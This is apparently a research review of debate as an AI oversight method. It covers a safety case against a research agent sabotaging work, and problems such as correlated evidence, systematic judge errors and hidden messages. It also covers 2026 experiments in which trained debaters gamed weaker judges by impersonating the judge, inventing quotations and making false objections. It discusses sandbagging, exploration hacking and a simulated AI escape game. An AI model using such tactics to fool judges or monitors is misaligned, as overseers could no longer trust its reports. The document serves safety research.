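The AI agent in the sketch does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent spends perhaps twelve hours on work that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To rule this out, a developer would have to defend four claims.

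| Claim | How a developer might support it | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | More training brings little improvement, and the models aren't holding back good strategies | A reliable way to tell whether models are holding back |
| Debaters who play that well rarely give wrong answers | A proof about the protocol, with evidence that human judgement is good enough and that arguments are stable | Any evidence of stability, and most of the evidence about judges |
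| The error rate stays low after deployment | Developers keep training the system on debates about its real work | A substitute for uses where even a few errors could do great harm |
| The deployment can tolerate that many errors | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the agent can't take that many before a reset | A good answer to work that misleads without saying anything false |

Holding back, or exploration hacking, means a model avoids trying a strategy that would win, so training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a certain counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. Buhl and colleagues guessed that exploration hacking was the main thing that could stop training from reaching good play, but said this was mostly a hunch.

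A sound protocol helps only with the second claim, and only in part. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an imaginary process, far too large to run, in which people judge every possible line of argument. Someone still has to show that this process would find the truth. It may miss what experts know only from experience, which could include a lot of good judgement about research. It may also accept falsehoods, because a term can change meaning between subclaims while the judge sees only the last step.

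That is the trick from the iceberg debate of 2019. Cross-examination dealt with it, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include cross-examination. The problem therefore came back when researchers changed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate. Any count of the remaining problems should still allow for solved ones coming back.

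The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 200 actions in each run, that 1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions fall at random, about one run in 25,000 will contain ten or more. But an agent could also average 1% by taking no bad actions in four runs out of five and ten in the fifth. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the effect of each error, and they rely on the resets to stop runs from coordinating. A developer would still need evidence about how errors cluster within a run, which an average doesn't provide.

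The sketch concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". One of its open problems is how much honest question-answering contributes to safe behaviour. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, and a system that gives correct answers could still do harm.

### Ten studies and one premise

A safety assessment of an advanced system will probably draw on many findings, none of them conclusive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, May 2026) argues that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that share assumptions. It gives the example of ten studies that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Even if each study is right about its own uncertainty, the overall assessment can still be far too confident.

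Some numbers show how far. Suppose each study has a 10% chance of misleading, which here means reporting "safe" whatever the truth is, and otherwise reports correctly. A reader who starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe then sees ten reports of "safe". A safe model always gets ten such reports. An unsafe one gets them only if all ten studies mislead. If the chance of that is *m*, the reader should now believe that the model is unsafe with probability

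*m* / (1 + *m*).

| How the studies can go wrong | Chance that all ten mislead | Chance that the model is unsafe after ten "safe" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Each for its own reasons | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Mostly for their own reasons, with a 1% chance that a shared premise is false | 1% | 1% |
| Only because one shared premise is false | 10% | 9% |

When everything rests on one premise, ten studies give no more assurance than one. In the middle row, each study still misleads 10% of the time, but any given pair misleads together 1.8% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the studies were independent. That difference makes the final risk about a hundred million times larger, yet it is small enough that a reviewer might reasonably ignore it.

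Comparing studies in pairs can fail to show how often all of them mislead together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) makes this point with a four-sided die, and the example also applies to studies. Suppose study A misleads if the die shows 1 or 2, study B if it shows 1 or 3, and study C if it shows 1 or 4. Each study misleads half the time, and each pair misleads together a quarter of the time, as if the studies were independent. But all three mislead together whenever the die shows 1, which is one time in four, while three independent studies would do so one time in eight. If study C instead misleads on 2 or 3, the figures for each pair are the same, but all three never mislead together.

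Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways findings can share errors. AI systems that do research may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may use the same methods. The correlations between errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts are easy to combine because the conclusion follows if every step holds. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on each other. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator is asked about this dependence, but the estimates won't reflect a dependence that neither debater knows about.

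The paper suggests borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another idea is to have an AI system carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate system could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer dependencies to think about, but a false premise behind all the original research would presumably carry over into the new studies. Having a system select the most important existing papers has a similar drawback, because people have to trust the selection.

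Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem to two earlier posts. The first is Christiano's 2020 proposal for what became imitative generalisation. The proposal requires a probability that a whole library of background statements is true, but Christiano largely assumes that people, with help from AI systems, can supply one. The difficulty itself appears in *Learning the smooth prior*, by Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. Irving wrote most of it in January 2021, and it came out in April 2022.

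Irving's example is a set of four statements that say, in slightly different words, that a husky is a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, lowers it to about 81% because that statement is independent of the others. People can tell how five statements are related, but not thousands that overlap to varying degrees. Someone could also argue for a wrong overall probability by choosing statements that only seem independent. Irving noted that this was "already a problem for stock debate about probabilistic statements".

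Shah wasn't convinced. He suggested that debaters could split the list in half, find the half they disagreed about and repeat, until they disagreed about a single statement given all the others. He accepted that a person couldn't judge that final disagreement directly, but thought that a standard debate, with a large document to quote from, could settle it. He argued that if it couldn't, ordinary debates on ordinary questions should have the same trouble. Irving replied that he didn't know what the transcript of such a debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that a workable version might not exist or might be hard to find. Shah meant his comparison with ordinary debates to cast doubt on the obstacle, but it could equally be a reason to worry about ordinary debates.

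The document also gives an example of separate debates relying on contradictory premises. Suppose that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system could recommend both policies in separate debates that each look fine. Hubinger proposed letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said on another question. This would catch the contradiction, but it wouldn't help if the system relied on the same false premise in both debates.

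### Judges who make the same mistakes

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but systematic errors don't, because if judges reliably fall for a certain kind of bad argument, training teaches the debaters to use it. A developer therefore has to show that human judgement doesn't depart too far from the truth, and that the model standing in for the judges doesn't depart too far from their decisions. Developers can check judges against known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to other subjects, where developers can look only for biases that somebody has already thought of.

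UK AISI's May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a rule that might make debate tolerate such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Before they begin, Bob picks a set containing at most that fraction of the questions, and during the debate he may replace the human answer to any question in the set with any answer he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of that size. The set is too large for Bob to write out, so the debate uses a saved copy of him, like the copies used in cross-examination, to check whether each question belongs to it.

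It is hard to say what ε is a fraction of. Suppose that people misjudge 1% of the questions they normally meet. The questions that debates end on aren't a typical sample, because each debater steers towards whatever point suits it best. If half of all debates end on a question from that 1%, the judge is wrong about half the time, even though the 1% figure is still correct. Developers can find out which questions debates end on by watching trained debaters, but they still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

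A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no source of correct answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, which wasn't a great option, according to the reply. The safety margin would then be only as large as useful progress allowed. If people's real error rate were higher than the chosen ε, developers wouldn't learn this from the procedure.

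The commenter also worried that the rule could be too strict. If ε is a fraction of all possible questions, the answers relevant to one narrow dispute may all fit within that fraction. Bob could then override them all, and an honest Alice would lose unless she could prove her case without any human judgement. Measuring ε over everyday questions instead may leave the judge exposed to steering. Measuring it over the questions that debates end on looks like the best option, but it must account for how debaters change with training.

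Systematic error was already a known problem before 2025, since the original debate paper had raised judges' biases. The more specific point, that debaters may concentrate on the questions people get wrong, seems to be newer. It follows quite directly from how debate works, so it is a little surprising that it took so long to become a condition in a formal protocol.

### Correct answers that serve another aim

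An AI system usually has many good answers to choose from, so even if every answer were correct and every judge reliable, a system with an aim of its own could choose the answers that suit it. *Unexploitable search*, another AISI post from May 2025, gives the example of asking an AI system which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice might be sound, while the system consistently failed to mention things the researchers had overlooked. A debate about any one piece of advice would correctly conclude that it was sound, because the harm would come from the pattern over many answers, which no single debate examines.

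In September 2026, Holland and colleagues described hidden messages that depend on the same freedom within a single debate. They distinguish honesty about the claim under debate from the safety of the whole exchange, because the framing and order of true points can also affect what a judge believes.

This may not be a separate problem. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* argued that the example describes ordinary underperformance. Advice that mentioned the overlooked point would be better, so training should reward it, as long as people can recognise the point once somebody raises it. On this view, the only remaining problem is harm too subtle for people to recognise even after a good explanation. The reply named two cases that the objection doesn't cover. A harmful choice may be easy for a model to make but hard for another model to explain to a person, which is close to the ELK problem.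 Harm may also build up over many steps that no overseer sees together. Both seem like real gaps, and the second directly affects the debate safety case, because the agent there produces many papers.

One remedy is to make the system choose randomly among good answers. But a random choice over all of them is too hard to compute, and a system could satisfy a cruder rule by varying trivial details. The post instead proposes a game in which Bob secretly picks a kind of answer and Alice then answers the question. Bob wins if her answer is of that kind and he can produce a similar, equally good one that isn't. Alice does best by spreading her answers widely, which makes it harder for them to serve a hidden aim. If every bad answer has a good one near it that scores about as well, at least half of her answers will be good under ideal play.

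The post deliberately starts with a weak goal, a bad-answer rate of one half. The commenter doubted that the approach could get from there to almost no bad answers, and thought it might push a harmless system towards harmful answers for the sake of variety. The reply was that harmless answers already vary so much that a system giving only those would be close to ideal play. This depends on what the space of good answers looks like, and the post had no experiments to settle it. The commenter preferred to keep the system close to how a person would have continued the same work. That takes either a lot of human effort or a good imitation of it, and may limit the system to human level.

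Parts of the idea were known before May 2025. The post acknowledges an overlap with earlier work on systems that learn to exploit their rewards over several steps, and the commenter had already published the alternative remedy. But researchers seem to have first treated the freedom to choose among correct answers as a gap in the safety argument for debate in 2025, seven years after the scheme appeared.

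### Unknown and neglected

The debate safety case and the research around it identified both problems that nobody had noticed before and problems that somebody had noticed but that hadn't changed anyone's plans. Either kind can look as if it was found late.

| Problem | Early mention | When researchers set it out as a gap in the safety argument | Time since debate's publication in May 2018 | Unknown or neglected? |
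|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated evidence | January 2021, public in April 2022 | May 2026 | 8 years | Neglected |
| Systematic human error | May 2018 | May 2025 | 7 years | Known from the start, with little formal work |
| Freedom left by correct answers | Shortly before May 2025, in related work | May 2025 | 7 years | Probably unknown to debate researchers for most of that time |

Correlated evidence is the clearest example of a neglected problem. Irving described it in January 2021, and in a comment under *Notes on Learning the Prior* he agreed that it was hard to get around. But the 2025 safety case, which he co-wrote, doesn't list it among the open problems. The safety case also suggests that several flawed but independent arguments might together make a decent safety case, without explaining how a developer would know that they were independent.

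This is excusable, because in 2021 the difficulty affected one step of imitative generalisation, a proposal that nobody knew how to carry out. It became more urgent when researchers began planning for AI systems to produce large amounts of safety research, which someone would then have to add up. Until then, researchers mostly didn't know how important the difficulty was. If recognising a problem means seeing that it is serious for people's actual plans, May 2026 is a fair date for this one. Using the date of Irving's document instead gives a lag of 32 months from the debate paper.

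More effort spent looking for new problems might have revealed the freedom left by correct answers sooner. But it would have done little to help with correlated evidence. For that, somebody had to review old worries and ask which of them would stop a developer from calling a system safe. A written safety case is well suited to this review because it makes premises without evidence easy to see.

Writing out a safety argument can't show how often a premise fails in practice. The blank box beside stability doesn't mean that stable arguments are rare, and the ten-study example doesn't show how many real studies share a false premise. Measuring that takes experiments and reanalysis like those in *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues. They revisited earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol, and they warn that evaluators' biases can lead to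 systematic errors. A longer list of premises also partly reflects how finely the argument has been divided, so anyone who lowers their confidence in debate because the safety case has many gaps should be careful about how much.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. Engineers in established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote before any such system existed and used to choose research topics. It still points to a limit, because a document written beforehand can't include hazards that appear only while people build and run the system.

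Buhl and colleagues also have to assume that the sketch's list of problems is complete. They name three things that could stop the imaginary process from finding the truth, then claim that there are no others. To support this claim, they suggest evidence that people have spent enough effort trying to break the argument, but they don't specify how much effort would be enough. They need a similar claim about the ways the agent could cause harm, for which they suggest consulting experts. A year later, three of the four researchers co-wrote the paper that set out correlated evidence as a major obstacle.

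## What training experiments with debate have shown

Most of the problems described so far came from proofs, thought experiments or experiments with human debaters. Experiments with language models can show whether those problems also appear in AI systems, and whether training brings out others that nobody had listed. There was little such evidence before 2026. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered questions about a short story that only the debaters could read, and training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Those debaters could obviously help the judge by quoting the story. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Most of the 2026 studies use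 this harder setting.

### When a critic helps the judge

Developers can have one model grade another's answers, in place of human raters, and use the grades as the training reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes such grades more accurate. A strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, all with answers that a computer can check.

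The study measured the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Right verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
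| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues found that in three of five pairings of a critic with a judge, debate made the judge approve wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony rather than check them. With only five pairings, this is more a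 hypothesis than a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later write-up that adds mathematics, reports gains in five of eight pairings.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time. The result therefore supports getting a second opinion, but it provides little evidence about the long exchanges that in theory make debate powerful.

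People may also make better use of a debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so individual judges went from below chance to slightly above it. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there was not statistically significant.

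Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may have been due to chance. Nobody trained the debaters in either study, so neither shows what debaters would learn to do to such judges.

### Training against a weaker judge

Debate should be most useful in training, but that is also where it is most likely to go wrong. A model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdicts provide the reward.

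The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. It judged each answer eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the baseline, the model played "Alice", who wrote a solution, and the judge saw only that solution. In the debate version, the model also played "Bob", who read the solution and wrote a critique. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's. Another run rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, to estimate how well she could do with a perfect judge. The other runs used known answers only to measure the results.

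At peak accuracy, the baseline model solved 72.6% of new problems, the debate model 74.7%, and the model trained on known answers 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an imperfect judge and a perfect one, though that is only about two percentage points. After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but the debate model stayed close to its best accuracy. This difference is probably more important than the gain at the peak, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

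In the baseline, without Bob, Alice cheated quite crudely by inserting comments in which she impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

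Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to that in the normal runs. The result is encouraging but, as they acknowledge, the test was fairly mild, because a model that has learned to misbehave may be harder to correct than one that has been told to.

It is less clear whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training without updating any models. It generated many solutions, critiques and rebuttals, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On some programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference.

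In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. The disagreement matters because debate is supposed to work by giving each side an opponent who learns to find its weakest point. The results may differ because choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples puts too little pressure on the proposer for a fixed critic's weaknesses to show, as Arcadia Alignment also suggests. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could also have missed a small effect.

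### How debaters exploited the judge

Some of Kenton and colleagues' success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. The team thinks debate training with current models will probably produce players that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

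A weaker judge made this worse. When the judge could not reason privately and had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge, but her replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and others, who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. That model's answers also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training.

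The proposer's answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because training only requires correct answers to do better than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 70% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. The judge still accepts correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours correct answers. But a developer who used the same judge to decide which answers to trust would throw away most of the correct ones. Whether the exploitation matters therefore depends on whether developers want a better model or a reliable verdict. Developers also can't safely assume that correct answers will keep their advantage on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy.

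The original debate paper, "AI Safety via Debate", had already raised the possibility that judges' biases would defeat the scheme. Training showed which biases debaters exploit first, and that one side can get most of the advantage. Rules that look fair can still favour the critic, who in the two-turn version speaks last and is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer.

Training Bob separately, using the known answers, gave a less expected result. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Debate was founded on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, yet here a critic that could recognise the truth had trouble getting the judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A better judge might solve the problem,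 which would make it an engineering fault rather than a conceptual one.

The clearest case of a problem that nobody seems to have listed comes from Brown, Kirch and colleagues. In 2026, they found that when they instructed debaters to underperform on one topic, improvements from training on other topics largely stopped carrying over to it. This happened through a mechanism they had not seen described before.

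### Obfuscated arguments remain untested

None of these experiments tests the problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, because none involves an argument too long for the opponent to read. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one debater could read the other's entire solution, and the debate ended after two or three turns. Debaters can write out arguments like these in full, and theory already handles that case best.

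Elasky and colleagues state that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol. Their reason is a little puzzling, because they describe the theory as being about one argument and one rebuttal, whereas the problem arose in debates with many rounds. But they are right that their results don't bear on the problem, because the critic examines a finished program or grid and nobody has to follow a long chain of subclaims.

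Guan and Hou came closest to a direct test by training models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. They used reading-comprehension questions. The prover and estimator were separate copies of the same model, mostly a very small one, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and stronger models checked the claims. In up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

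Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural gap between good incentives and what models can learn through training, not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't really support that, since the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and badly split claims. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger models' labels for individual subclaims, whereas the original protocol uses outside judgement only at the bottom level.

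The experiment shows that a good estimator can be hard to train even though the theorem proves that one exists. But a prover that can't split a claim sensibly also can't hide a flaw in the pieces, and Guan and Hou say they did not measure obfuscation.

No experiment published since 2024 appears to have directly tested how trained language models handle obfuscated arguments. A suitable test would use long arguments, each with a flaw whose location the experimenters know, and measure how much better than chance an honest debater does at finding it. Guan and Hou propose a similar test, to be run only after researchers have got the training to work on easier cases.

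### What happens as the capability gap grows

In most of these experiments, the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate what happens when the gap widens in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had many pairs of models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat oversight. The games were debate, with the judge as overseer; the deduction game Mafia; a contest to hide or find malicious code; and a simulated escape from an AI company.

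The study rates players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*ᴳ and its opponent's is *E*ᴴ, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind in that game would win one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues rated general capability separately, using a public leaderboard of chatbots. They fitted lines showing how skill in each game changes with general capability, then extended the lines to larger gaps.

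They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each succeed together only 51% of the time. Smaller gaps at each stage can still make this worthwhile. With the best number of stages and a total gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rates were:

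- 51.7% for debate;
- 13.5% for Mafia;
- 10.0% for malicious code;
- 9.4% for the simulated escape.

Debate's estimated advantage over guessing is less than two percentage points, and it disappears at larger gaps. Elasky and colleagues cite debate as having the highest success rate of the four games. Its rate is by far the highest because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

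These estimates aren't a forecast for trained debaters, because the experimenters only instructed models to deceive and didn't train them to. They also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other and that the fitted lines would continue. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on several sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

### How much a success at this scale counts

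Researchers need checkable answers to know whether debate works, but debate is most useful on tasks without them. Persuasive nonsense may be easier to spot in a mathematical solution than in a research plan. The models in these studies also tend to be related. Kenton and colleagues' judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and the gap between them was small. The judge could solve about 67% of the new problems by itself, and the debate model could solve about 75% at its best. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing a much more capable system might face different kinds of failure, but they note that companies may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would be more like their experiment.

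Another reason not to expect obfuscated arguments yet is that training reinforces whatever wins, and so far long critiques, invented quotations and emphatic language have been enough. In the 2019 experiments with people, obfuscation became more important once new rules had blocked easier tricks. The same may happen with AI debaters, in which case obfuscated arguments would appear only after researchers have fixed the simpler problems.

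Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that obfuscated arguments will defeat debate on hard research questions. An experiment on problems with short mathematical solutions might be 95% as likely to succeed if that person is right as if they are wrong. Seeing it succeed should then lower their estimate only to about 49%.

The same success is much stronger evidence against the worry that training models to win arguments makes them more persuasive but no more accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy would stay near its peak in one such experiment out of five if the worry were justified, and in four out of five if it were not. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is a 20% chance that the worry is justified. The real change should probably be smaller, because Kenton and colleagues adjusted the rules until neither side dominated. Their result also concerns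 mathematics, where being right may help an honest debater more than it would in other subjects.

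## Estimating how many problems remain from those already found

Seven conceptual problems in debate and related schemes took researchers a year or more to recognise as serious. Six affect debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it in May 2018, and some of those also affect iterated amplification. The seventh affects the doubly-efficient protocol of November 2023.

| Problem | Scheme and date | First mention | Recognition | Lag | How researchers found it | State in late 2026 |
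|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters shift the meaning of ambiguous words | Debate, May 2018 | None known before 2019 | February 2020 | 21 months | Debates between people | Answered by cross-examination, but open again in prover-estimator debate |
| A model reports what people would believe (ELK) | Debate and amplification, 2018 | Before 2018, at MIRI | June 2020 | 25 months | Thought experiments | Reframed, and still open |
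| Obfuscated arguments | Debate, May 2018 | May 2018 | December 2020 | 31 months | Debates between people | Answered under assumptions |
| Judges make systematic errors | Debate, May 2018 | May 2018 | May 2025 | 84 months | Writing out a safety argument | Open |
| Correct answers leave room for another aim | Debate, May 2018 | Shortly before May 2025 | May 2025 | 84 months | Writing out a safety argument | Open |
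| Correlated evidence | Debate, May 2018 | January 2021 | May 2026 | 96 months | Working out how a safety assessment would combine findings | Open |
| Honest debates carry hidden messages | Doubly-efficient debate, November 2023 | May 2025, as a related worry | September 2026 | 34 months | Mathematical proof | Open |

Obfuscated arguments count as "answered under assumptions" because the newest protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, still covers only stable arguments. ELK counts as "reframed" because the Alignment Research Center shifted its focus from truthful reporters to explanations of a model's behaviour. In a 2022 comment under the Center's contest results, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three, and nobody has solved it since.

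The median lag is 34 months. The true figure is probably higher, because the lag can only be measured for problems that have already been found. For example, a problem with debate that takes twelve years to recognise can't appear in the table before 2030.

### Biases in the record

The count of seven depends on how the problems are divided. Barnes and Christiano listed at least seven problems that they fixed with new rules, and only one of them, ambiguity, has a row here. Adding the others would bring the total to at least 13. The list could also be shorter. Hidden messages are arguably a case of the freedom that correct answers leave. Obfuscated arguments and ELK could be counted as one problem, since both involve things a model knows but can't justify to a person. Judges' errors were a concern from the start, so they may not belong on a list of problems found late. These changes would reduce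 the total to four.

The table leaves out exploration hacking, where a model avoids strategies that training would reinforce, because it threatens reinforcement learning in general. Someone could reasonably include it, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats it as one of the main obstacles.

Hindsight makes the dates of first mentions less reliable. The original 2018 debate paper gave ten reasons to worry, which cover so much ground that a reader who knows about a later problem can nearly always find a sentence that seems to anticipate it. For example, the table dates the first mention of correlated evidence to Irving's document of January 2021. But the 2018 paper had already noted that many judgements combine several lines of evidence while a debate follows only one, and expressed doubt that its suggested remedy would work in general. That could count as a first mention,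 although it doesn't cover findings that share a false premise. Recognition dates are a bit more reliable, since they require somebody to have treated the problem as serious, but assigning them also takes judgement.

More people probably worked on oversight in 2025 than in 2019. If the number of problems found per year stays level while effort grows, fewer are found per unit of effort. The dates when problems were found therefore can't show on their own whether the problems are running out.

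The record also comes from only a few people. Christiano or Irving, who both helped invent debate, took part in the work behind six of the seven rows. The exception is hidden messages, which Holland and colleagues found. This may partly reflect who had the background to look, but it means the record shows what one small, closely connected group was able to notice. A problem that this group tends to overlook could stay off the list for a long time.

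Finally, the table leaves out problems that researchers found immediately. The 2018 paper that introduced debate also described its difficulty with random processes, and Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the stability assumption together with their protocol. Omitting such cases makes researchers look slower than they are. It also means that the table can't show what share of problems are found late, because nobody has counted the ones found immediately.

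### What the number of finds implies

Suppose for now that the count is right. Let *N* be the number of problems a scheme has, *K* the number found, and *R* the number remaining. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that the research done so far finds any given problem, and assume that each problem is found or missed independently of the others. Any estimate of *R* from *K* depends on what someone believed about *N* before learning *K*.

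If *N* is fixed and known, then *R* = *N* − *K*, and each problem found reduces *R* by one. Someone was reasoning roughly this way if they read about obfuscated arguments at the end of 2020 and felt that debate was now one problem closer to working.

Now suppose that problems could lie in a great many places, each with a small and independent chance of containing one. The total then follows a Poisson distribution, with some mean λ. The chance of finding *k* problems and leaving *r* is the chance that there are *k* + *r* in all, times the chance that research finds exactly *k* of them:

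P(*K* = *k*, *R* = *r*) = [e^(−λ) λ^(*k*+*r*) / (*k*+*r*)!] × [(*k*+*r*)! / (*k*! *r*!)] *p*^*k* (1−*p*)^*r*

The factor (*k*+*r*)! cancels, and the rest separates into a part that contains only *k* and a part that contains only *r*:

P(*K* = *k*, *R* = *r*) = [e^(−*p*λ) (*p*λ)^*k* / *k*!] × [e^(−(1−*p*)λ) ((1−*p*)λ)^*r* / *r*!]

So *K* and *R* are independent. If λ is known, the expected number remaining is (1−*p*)λ whether research has found no problems or twenty. This is because finding a problem in one place gives no information about the other places if each had its own separate chance of containing one.

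But nobody knows λ for an oversight scheme. A convenient way to describe uncertainty about it is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. Its density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ). Finding *k* problems multiplies this by a term proportional to λ^*k* e^(−*p*λ), so the result is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *k* and rate *b* + *p*. The expected number remaining is then

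E[*R* | *k*] = (1−*p*)(*a*+*k*) / (*b*+*p*).

With a shape of 2, a rate of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.5, λ has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the formula reduces to 0.5 × (2 + *k*). Each find now adds 0.5 to the expected number of problems remaining.

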